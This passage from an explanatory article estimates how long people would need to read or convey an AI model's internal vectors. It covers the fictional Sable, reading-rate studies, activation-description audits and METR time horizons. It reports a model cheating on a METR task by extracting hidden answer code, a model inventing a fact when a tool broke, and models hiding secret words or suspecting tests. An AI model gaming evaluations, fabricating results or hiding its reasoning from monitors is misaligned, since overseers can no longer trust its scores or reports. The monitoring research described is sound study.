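where H(a) is the entropy of an event with probability a. For four options and an accuracy of 70%, the minimum is 2 − 0.88 − 0.48 = 0.64 bits. A channel that raised accuracy from 25 to 70% might have carried less than one bit about the answer, or it might have carried thousands of bits about other things. A rise from 68 to 71% says even less about the total.

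Two channels can carry different amounts of information and still produce equal scores if both carry what the task requires. CODI scored almost the same on GSM8K with vectors as with text, 41.6% against 42.1%, because the problems required passing on only a few small numbers. The model receiving a message may also ignore part of it or work out missing information from the question. To find out whether a wider channel carries more useful information, researchers need tasks for which one token per step is clearly too little. They also need to change the vectors and check whether the answers change accordingly.

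### Frontier models

As of October 2026, public evidence doesn't show that any frontier model uses latent reasoning in the strict sense. The evidence doesn't rule this out either, because the leading companies keep their architectures secret. The reported looping in OpenAI's Astra wouldn't count as latent reasoning in this sense.

OpenAI's measurements show that Astra's written reasoning is substantially less useful for monitoring than the reasoning of earlier OpenAI models. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but says the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being a significant part of it. Redwood treats latent reasoning as a change that companies could still make, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice the opaque serial depth of the deepest open models. Twice that depth is about 34,000, which a model as deep as Llama-3.1-8B would exceed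 at its thirteenth latent step.

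## Converting vectors into human reading or speaking time

Some writers express the size of a machine's computation as the time a person would need to read, speak or think the same amount in words. The conversion has four steps:

1. Count the vectors that the machine produces.
2. Choose how many words each vector is worth.
3. Choose how many words a person gets through per minute, and for how many hours a day.
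4. Divide the machine's words by the number of words a person gets through in a year.

For N vectors worth w words each, and a person who manages r words a minute for h hours a day, the formula is

years = N × w / (r × 60 × h × 365.25).

A text already consists of words, so converting it to reading time doesn't require the second step. The Psychologist, a British magazine, told its readers that a paper of more than 19,000 words would take about 80 minutes to read. That is 19,000 divided by 238 words a minute, the average reading speed given in the paper. For vectors, the second step affects the result more than any other step and has the least evidence behind it.

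### Sable's fourteen thousand years

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this calculation to a fictional AI called Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the danger of human extinction from superhuman AI. Sable does most of its reasoning in vectors of 16,384 numbers. The figures appear in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version of the story. Sable produces 100 vectors a second on each of 200,000 GPUs, the processors that run AI models, and it keeps going for 16 hours:

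100 × 200,000 × 16 × 3,600 = 1.152 trillion vectors.

The book gives the figure of 1.152 trillion vectors as "over 1 trillion". It assumes that each vector counts as one English word and that a person thinks at 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day. That is 192,000 words a day, or 70.1 million a year. At that rate, one trillion words would take about 14,260 years, which the book rounds to "fourteen thousand years". The full 1.152 trillion would take about 16,400 years.

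A single GPU produces 100 vectors a second, while the person thinks 3.33 words a second. Sable runs for 16 hours, the same length as the person's day, so each GPU does 30 days' worth of human thinking in that time. Across 200,000 GPUs, the total is 6 million human days.

Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly say they are assuming that each vector is worth one word. They add that the time would be "much longer yet" if each of Sable's vectors contained more meaning than a word. By the same arithmetic, it would be shorter if each contained less.

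In the video, Sable reasons in tokens because AI in Context wanted it to resemble current models more closely. Tokens have a standard conversion to words, with an English token being about three quarters of a word. At the book's rate, a trillion tokens would take a person about 10,700 years.

### How fast people read and speak

The book uses 200 words a minute as a speed of thought. The closest measurements are of reading and speaking.

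In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies of silent reading with 18,573 participants. He included only studies in which at least ten healthy adults read normal text in their native language, for comprehension or for fun. He left out proofreading and tests that showed one word at a time. The average for English non-fiction was 238 words a minute, and most adults fell between 175 and 300. Fiction averaged 260, because its words are shorter. For reading aloud, 77 studies with 5,965 participants gave an average of 183.

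Textbooks had long put normal reading at 300 words a minute. One source for that number was a table of ten skilled readers who averaged 308, and Brysbaert found that they were probably undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His own average is also based mostly on university students. One study found that students read 248 words a minute and other adults 218.

Audiobook narrators speak 140 to 180 words a minute, but *A Lingering Question Addressed* cites studies in which listeners understood speech well at up to 275. *Does reading speed matter?* reports that the fastest confirmed reading with comprehension is about 800 words a minute, reached in a laboratory where the words appeared one after another in the same place so that readers didn't have to move their eyes.

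The book's rate of 200 words a minute is reasonable because it lies between the averages for reading aloud and reading silently. Its 16-hour day has less support, since people read for 80 minutes at a time in the longest study that Brysbaert found.

A rate in bits avoids counting words, which vary in length between languages. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compared 17 languages and found that speech carries about 39 bits a second on average. According to Language Magazine, ten native speakers of each language read aloud 15 short texts about everyday situations. For each language, the researchers measured how many syllables people spoke per second and how hard it was to predict a syllable from the one before it.

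Multiplying bits per syllable by syllables per second gives bits per second. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary by CNRS, the French research organisation that took part, gives a range of 5 to 8 bits per syllable, depending on the language. At 39 bits per second, speakers would say 7.8 syllables per second in a language with 5 bits per syllable and 4.9 in one with 8.

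### Changing one assumption at a time

The table starts from the book's rounded calculation and changes one assumption in each row. The rows in bits replace both words per vector and words per minute with figures in bits, since the two must be in the same unit.

| Assumption changed | Years for 1 trillion vectors | Basis for the new figure |
|---|---|---|
| None (one word per vector, 200 words a minute, 16 hours a day) | 14,260 | chosen by Yudkowsky and Soares |
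| 238 words a minute | about 12,000 | measured, silent reading |
| 183 words a minute | about 15,600 | measured, reading aloud |
| 800 words a minute | about 3,600 | measured, laboratory maximum |
| 8 hours a day | about 28,500 | chosen |
| One new word per hundred vectors | about 143 | chosen |
| 820 words per vector | about 12 million | measured in a storage test |
| 4,866 bits per vector, 39 bits a second | about 6 million | both measured, the bits per vector in a storage test |
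| 262,144 bits per vector, 39 bits a second | about 320 million | storage ceiling of 16,384 16-bit numbers; measured speech rate |

The reading rate makes little difference to the total. Going from a slow reader at 175 words a minute to a fast one at 300 shortens it from 16,300 years to 9,500, whereas varying the number of words per vector changes it from 143 years to 12 million, a factor of 82,000. Better measurements of reading speed would therefore barely reduce the uncertainty in the total.

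The table includes a figure of one new word per hundred vectors to show how far the total falls if successive vectors mostly repeat each other. This could happen if a model needs many steps to work out one intermediate result, because a reader would learn nothing new from most of those steps. Nobody has measured this figure for a large model.

The 820 words correspond to the gain of 1,094 tokens per vector that Kuratov and colleagues measured for books with Llama-3.1-8B. Applying this figure to Sable assumes that a model fills every vector as densely as their search did, and that each vector carries new information.

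Sable's vectors are four times as long as those in the experiment, so their capacity might be higher, but the number of words they hold in practice could still be small. The sizes of the machine and its vectors aren't enough to determine that number, because Yudkowsky and Soares invented Sable's hardware and speed for the story.

Experiments with latent reasoning give some idea of how many words a vector carries in practice. CODI's six vectors for a three-step word problem held two intermediate numbers. Counting each number as a word gives a third of a word per vector, or about 4,750 years for a trillion vectors. Deng and colleagues' Latent-SFT used 12.8 vectors in place of 70.1 written tokens, so each vector replaced 5.5 tokens, or 4.1 words. At that rate, a trillion vectors would take about 59,000 years.

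The book's figure of one word per vector lies between these two estimates, but they support it only weakly because both experiments used easy problems and models with about a billion parameters. The Latent-SFT estimate also counts all the text that the vectors replaced, including words the model may not have needed to represent.

### Why words and bits disagree

The rows for 820 words and 4,866 bits describe the same vectors from the same experiment but give different times. At 200 words a minute, a person needs 4.1 minutes for 820 words, about twice the 2.1 minutes needed for 4,866 bits at 39 bits a second.

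The two rows use different amounts of information per word. In the storage test, 820 words carried 4,866 bits, or 5.9 bits per word. Reading aloud at 183 words a minute and 39 bits a second conveys 12.8 bits per word. Much of the gap is probably because Llama predicts each token from all the text before it, and so needs fewer bits for the same words, while Coupé and colleagues measured how well one syllable predicts the next.

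A fair conversion would use the same kind of predictor to measure the information in a person's words and in a vector. Fiction carries about 4.9 bits per word under a large Llama model, so reading it aloud at 183 words a minute conveys about 15 bits a second. At that rate, conveying the information in a trillion vectors of 4,866 bits each would take about 15 million years instead of 6 million. It would take about 23 million years at the 10 bits a second that some researchers estimate for human thought and behaviour as a whole.

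The figure of 39 bits a second is therefore safe to use for comparing languages, because Coupé and colleagues measured them all in the same way. But a language model's bits are measured on a different scale, and dividing them by 39 changes the result here by a factor of 2.6. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about what the vectors contain, but larger than the difference between a slow reader and a fast one.

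### Reading descriptions of activations

The same arithmetic can help in planning how to inspect a model. Someone who wants to know what a model represented while it wrote an answer can read a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations. They can count the words in these descriptions instead of guessing how many words a vector is worth.

A 300-token description of one activation has about 225 words and takes 57 seconds to read at 238 words a minute. An answer of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 activations at any one layer. Reading descriptions of them all takes about 16 hours, while reading the answer takes about three minutes. For all 32 layers of a model like Llama-3.1-8B, the descriptions would take 504 hours to read, or 63 eight-hour working days.

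These hours measure how long the descriptions take to read, so they would change with the length of the descriptions even if the vectors stayed the same. At 500 tokens per description, close to the maximum that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues allowed, one layer would take 26 hours. The estimate leaves out the time to check the descriptions, many of which contain invented details. Reading a 300-token description of each of Sable's trillion vectors would take about 2.7 million years.

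Auditors reduce the work by reading only a sample. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 50 descriptions per response to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. At 300 tokens each, 50 descriptions take 47 minutes to read. One of their comparison sets contained 50 programming transcripts, so its 2,500 descriptions would take about 39 hours to read. They had a language model grade the descriptions instead. To check the grader, two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, which is about three hours of reading at this length, and agreed with its grades 97% of the time.

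Sampling can miss something that appears in only one short passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is partly why the descriptions in the blackmail scenario mentioned a suspected test less often than Opus 4.6's written output did. They sampled 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long. If a suspicion takes up 50 tokens of a 5,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 40% chance of including any of it.

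A small sample of activations works better for properties that show up throughout a text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the model Qwen3-8B either a text or descriptions of four to eight activations from random places in it, then asked about the author's age group, the author's native language or the historical period. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. A person could read eight such descriptions in under eight minutes.

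Bazzani and Mossing also tried averaging the activations at several neighbouring positions and describing the average. They scaled each activation to length 1 first, so that large ones wouldn't dominate. Here is the effect on the reading time for a 1,000-token answer, with 300 tokens per description:

| Positions averaged | Descriptions | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 15.8 hours |
| 4 | 250 | 3.9 hours |
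| 16 | 63 | 1 hour |
| 64 | 16 | 15 minutes |
| 256 | 4 | 4 minutes |

When each description covers 256 positions, reading the descriptions of the activations takes hardly longer than reading the answer. How much information this loses depends on how widely the model spreads it across positions. Bazzani and Mossing used models that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret. The descriptions revealed the word mainly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging over more positions diluted that information and steadily reduced the share of secret words recovered.

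The result was different when Qwen3-8B invented a fact because a tool it needed was broken. Descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention the invention. Averaging over more positions made the invention easier to detect until the window became longer than the passage, and harder after that. Scores on this test varied a lot between training runs, so the best window size is uncertain.

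An autoencoder trained on averages of 4 to 256 activations recovered more of the secret words from wide windows than one trained only on single positions, but it still did worse with wide windows than with single activations. An auditor who doesn't know in advance whether a signal is brief or widespread could read the wide averages first, then check single positions wherever something looks suspicious. Checking one 256-token window position by position would take about four hours.

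## Judging what a human-time figure leaves out

The figure of fourteen thousand years for the fictional AI Sable comes from comparing a machine's vectors with a person's words. Nearly all of those vectors stay inside the machine, while the words cover only the mental activity that a person could speak aloud. People also have internal states, which the conversion doesn't count.

### Ten bits a second

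Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, compare what goes into a person with what comes out. The two biologists, who work at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion. Their main example is a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. That is two words a second, with five characters per word and about 1 bit per character:

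2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second.

In an interview with The Transmitter, they said that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and picking one of 1,000 takes 10 bits.

The count includes only differences that matter to the task. Holding a key down for 91 or 92 milliseconds types the same letter, so Zheng and Meister treat the difference as noise. Without a task, the number of bits would depend on how finely someone measured the movement. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, describes the rate as how much uncertainty about the outcome a person can eliminate per second. The rate therefore does not measure everything that happens in the brain.

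Other activities give similar results:

| Activity | Calculation | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second at 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | bits per syllable times syllables per second | 39 |

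The figure for speech is high partly because it includes much of the redundancy of language, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites an estimate based on words instead of sounds, which puts speech at about 13 bits a second, close to the typist's rate.

For the senses, Zheng and Meister start with the cones, the cells in the eye that detect colour. One cone can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has 6 million of them, which makes 1.6 billion bits a second. The estimate is lower at the optic nerve. Its million fibres fire at most about 50 times a second on average and carry about 2 bits each time, so its capacity is about 100 million bits a second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) cites an estimate of 10 million for the same fibres. All of these figures are far above 10 bits a second, but they differ by a factor of up to 160.

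### Objections to the ten bits

Zheng and Meister consider several objections, including the case of an artist who paints detailed cityscapes from memory after a helicopter flight. If he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits a second. Another objection is that many people feel their inner life is far richer than anything they can express. They call this feeling an illusion, which arises because a person can do only one of about 1,000 possible things in the next second but feels as if all of them were happening at once.

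*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* summarises a different objection, published by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. In their view, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think occupies most of the nervous system's neurons and carries most of a person's information. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

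In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle estimates that posture alone would need about 465 bits a second. He writes for Paradromics, which has an interest in high rates because it makes brain implants. Even at his figure, the senses take in about two million times as much information. But converting a machine's bits into human time at 465 bits a second instead of 10 makes the number of years 46 times smaller.

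### The same method applied to a brain

Suppose we treat a human brain as Yudkowsky and Soares treat one of Sable's processors. We record its state 100 times a second and count each recording as one word. At the book's thinking speed of 200 words a minute, a person would need 30 days to think through one day of their own brain activity.

Counting bits makes the mismatch much larger. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* reports that the brain has over 85 billion neurons, a third of them in the cortex, its outer layer. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cortical neuron transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as a person's whole behaviour. About 28 billion such neurons would transmit 280 billion bits a second. Reading out one second of this activity would take about 890 years at 10 bits a second, or about 230 years at the 39 bits a second of speech.

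Adding up the neurons' rates gives too high a total, because neurons share much of their information and the sum counts it repeatedly. The same is true of the numbers in a machine's vectors. Any large living or artificial network will produce an enormous figure if we count its internal signals and then calculate how long they would take to convey at the speed of speech, so the figure alone can't show that a machine thinks more than a person does.

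The book's comparison can be defended as one of thinking with thinking if each vector amounts to a step of thought that a person would put into a word. That assumption needs evidence. A vector may instead be closer to one moment of activity in a brain, and a single word takes many such moments.

### Parallel work

Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the brain's input and output would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel at 10 bits a second each. People can't, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time. Machines can run many streams at once, but running a thousand of them for an hour is different from running one for a thousand hours.

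Suppose a job would take one worker 100 hours. Five of those hours go to steps that each depend on the result of the one before, and the other 95 can be divided freely. With 1,000 workers, the divisible part takes less than six minutes, but the whole job still takes 5.1 hours. Multiplying 1,000 workers by 5.1 hours gives about 5,100 hours of labour, but only 100 of those hours are work, because most of the workers spend most of the time waiting.

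Parallel work helps much more when the attempts are independent. If each of 1,000 attempts at a proof has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, at least one will almost certainly succeed. The human-time total is the same in this case as in the previous one. Sable's fourteen thousand years is the sum over 200,000 processors that each run for only 16 hours, so it doesn't describe any single train of thought, even if the processors exchange results along the way.

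### Vectors that repeat one another

Adding up the information in many vectors gives the right total only if none of it is repeated. Suppose 1,000 successive vectors hold 500 bits each, but 95% of each vector's information was already in the one before. The first vector contributes 500 bits and the other 999 contribute 25 bits each, so the series holds 25,475 bits. Adding 500 bits for every vector would give 500,000, about twenty times too many, and the human-time figure would be too long by the same factor.

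The eye shows how much difference this can make. Circuits in the retina compress the cones' signal at least tenfold before it enters the optic nerve. Neighbouring cones often receive nearly the same light, so their signals are partly redundant. Some information is probably lost too, since the retina keeps mainly the features that later stages use.

If 1,000 processors run the same model on the same prompt without random sampling, they compute the same vectors, apart from rounding errors, so the thousand copies hold no more information than one.

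### Long calculations with short answers

Someone could check by hand whether 1,000,003 is prime by dividing it by each of the 168 primes below 1,000. At 20 seconds per division, this takes 56 minutes. The answer, that it is prime, carries at most 1 bit, so conveying it at 10 bits a second takes a tenth of a second. That figure correctly measures the time needed to convey the answer, but it leaves out the time spent finding it.

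Zheng and Meister give the example of AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, so it turns an image of 1.2 million bits into an answer of 10 bits. Most of its internal activity serves to discard information that doesn't matter to the category. Converting that activity into reading time would give a large figure, even though the network produces only one label.

Counting vectors also doesn't show how unevenly information is spread over a text. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations for each token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and somewhat more for a long context. In the earlier medicine example, it would need about as many operations for "not", which carried 0.15 bits, as for "medicine", which carried 10. It would use nearly 70 times as many operations per bit on "not".

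People adjust their effort more than language models do. In *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019), participants took 32 milliseconds longer to react to a stimulus in a sequence for each additional bit of surprise. If reaction time kept rising at that rate up to 10 bits, a stimulus as surprising as "medicine" would take about a third of a second longer than one as predictable as "not". Converting every vector into the same number of words counts easy and hard tokens as equal amounts of thought.

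### Time, tokens and operations

Several other measures avoid the step from vectors to words. Each one suits a particular purpose.

| Measure | What it is good for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | planning how long to wait for a result | how much work ran in parallel |
| Tokens per second | comparing speeds of writing | how much each token contributes |
| Operations | estimating the hardware needed | whether the operations were useful |
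| Skilled people's time for the same task | comparing the difficulty of tasks | how the machine reached its result |
| Cost of the same result | deciding whether to use a machine or a person | who would finish first |

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, puts a typical language model's writing speed at about 200 bits a second, 20 times the human rate of 10. The model's figure comes from 30 tokens a second, two tokens per word and 12 bits per word, which gives 180. But the human rate comes from Zheng and Meister's typist and counts only 5 bits per word. At 5 bits per word, the model writes 75 bits a second, which is 7.5 times the typist's rate.

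Comparing operations requires an estimate for the brain, and estimates vary widely. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) reports Merkle's 1989 estimate of 10^12 to 10^15 logical operations a second. Olin-Ammentorp estimates about 20 trillion synaptic operations a second per watt, or 400 trillion for a 20-watt brain. But he lists 500 billion synapses (connections between neurons) and an average of 0.7 signals a second, which would give only 350 billion operations a second. His result makes sense if he meant 500 trillion synapses. Zheng and Meister use 100 trillion synapses, which would give 70 trillion operations a second at the same signalling rate.

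Under Merkle's range, one second of brain activity would equal 62 to 62,500 tokens from the model with 8 billion parameters. At 30 tokens a second, the model would take between 2 seconds and 35 minutes to generate that many. Even a precise estimate of brain activity wouldn't settle the comparison, because nobody knows how many multiplications in a language model are equivalent to one signal across a synapse.

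### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, compares machines with people by the tasks they can complete. Its measure, the time horizon, works as follows:

1. Skilled people carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. A model attempts the same tasks, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed.
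4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

If a model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people 15 minutes, 50% of those that take an hour and 20% of those that take four hours, its 50% time horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Those horizons would be the same whether the model took two minutes or two days on the one-hour tasks.

The original tasks ranged from ones that took a person a second to research problems on which most experts could make progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

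The figure for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's task set contains few very long tasks and that many of their human times are guesses. In May 2026, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that task set.

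The choice of tasks also changes the results for models that METR has already tested. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the researchers added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful,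 and the models were below human level at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Results instead of thought

A time horizon measures which results a model can produce, but not whether the model reasoned its way to them, remembered them or cheated. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. A person might need hours to do that task honestly, but those hours would be a poor estimate of how much thinking the model did when it copied the answer.

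Critics also question how well the horizon describes ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of people. Automatic scoring favours tasks with clear answers, and few of the tasks have a penalty for mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates are 33 times the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the horizon at Google. The internal data cover real research work, which is messier than the test tasks, so the gap doesn't mean that METR's times for its own tasks are wrong by that much.

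METR has also tried other measures. For its September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a measure based on the same contest called the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a model and a person would achieve the same improvement.

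People needed about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, which METR priced at about $2,500. Six models started from an already highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. Under this measure, a vector counts as work only if the result improves. The measure also includes effort wasted by both people and models, which matters because most of the human hours went into ideas that failed.

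### When a human-time figure is useful

Large numbers of tokens mean little to most readers, and a time in years gives them a sense of scale. The difference in speed between people and machines is also real. Zheng and Meister note that programs playing the video game StarCraft against people have to slow down to a rate of action people can sustain.

A human-time figure can be a sound lower bound if it counts words that were actually written and assumes a fast reader. Suppose 1,000 agents, programs that work on tasks by themselves, each write 30 tokens a second for 16 hours. They produce 1.73 billion tokens, or about 1.3 billion words. At 238 words a minute for eight hours a day, one person would need 31 years to read them. At 800 words a minute, the fastest confirmed rate with comprehension, it would still take more than nine years. So a company couldn't keep a promise that one employee would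 read everything the agents wrote, whatever the text contained.

An honest figure has to disclose the following:

| What to disclose | For the 1,000 agents |
|---|---|
| What the figure counts | written tokens |
| How many words or bits each unit is worth, and why | three quarters of a word, a rule of thumb for English |
| Whether that value is a storage ceiling, a measured capacity, information in ordinary use or usable information | none of these, since it counts words and not their information |
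| The human activity, its speed and the hours per day | reading at 238 or 800 words a minute, eight hours a day |
| The number of parallel streams and how long each one ran | 1,000 streams of 16 hours |
| Any correction for repetition | none, so much of the text may say the same thing |
| The range under other reasonable assumptions | 9 to 31 years |
| The conclusion that the figure supports | one person can't read all of the text |

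Anyone who gives a figure in bits should also name the predictor used to calculate it. Claiming a lower bound for vectors would require evidence that each vector adds at least the stated number of words.
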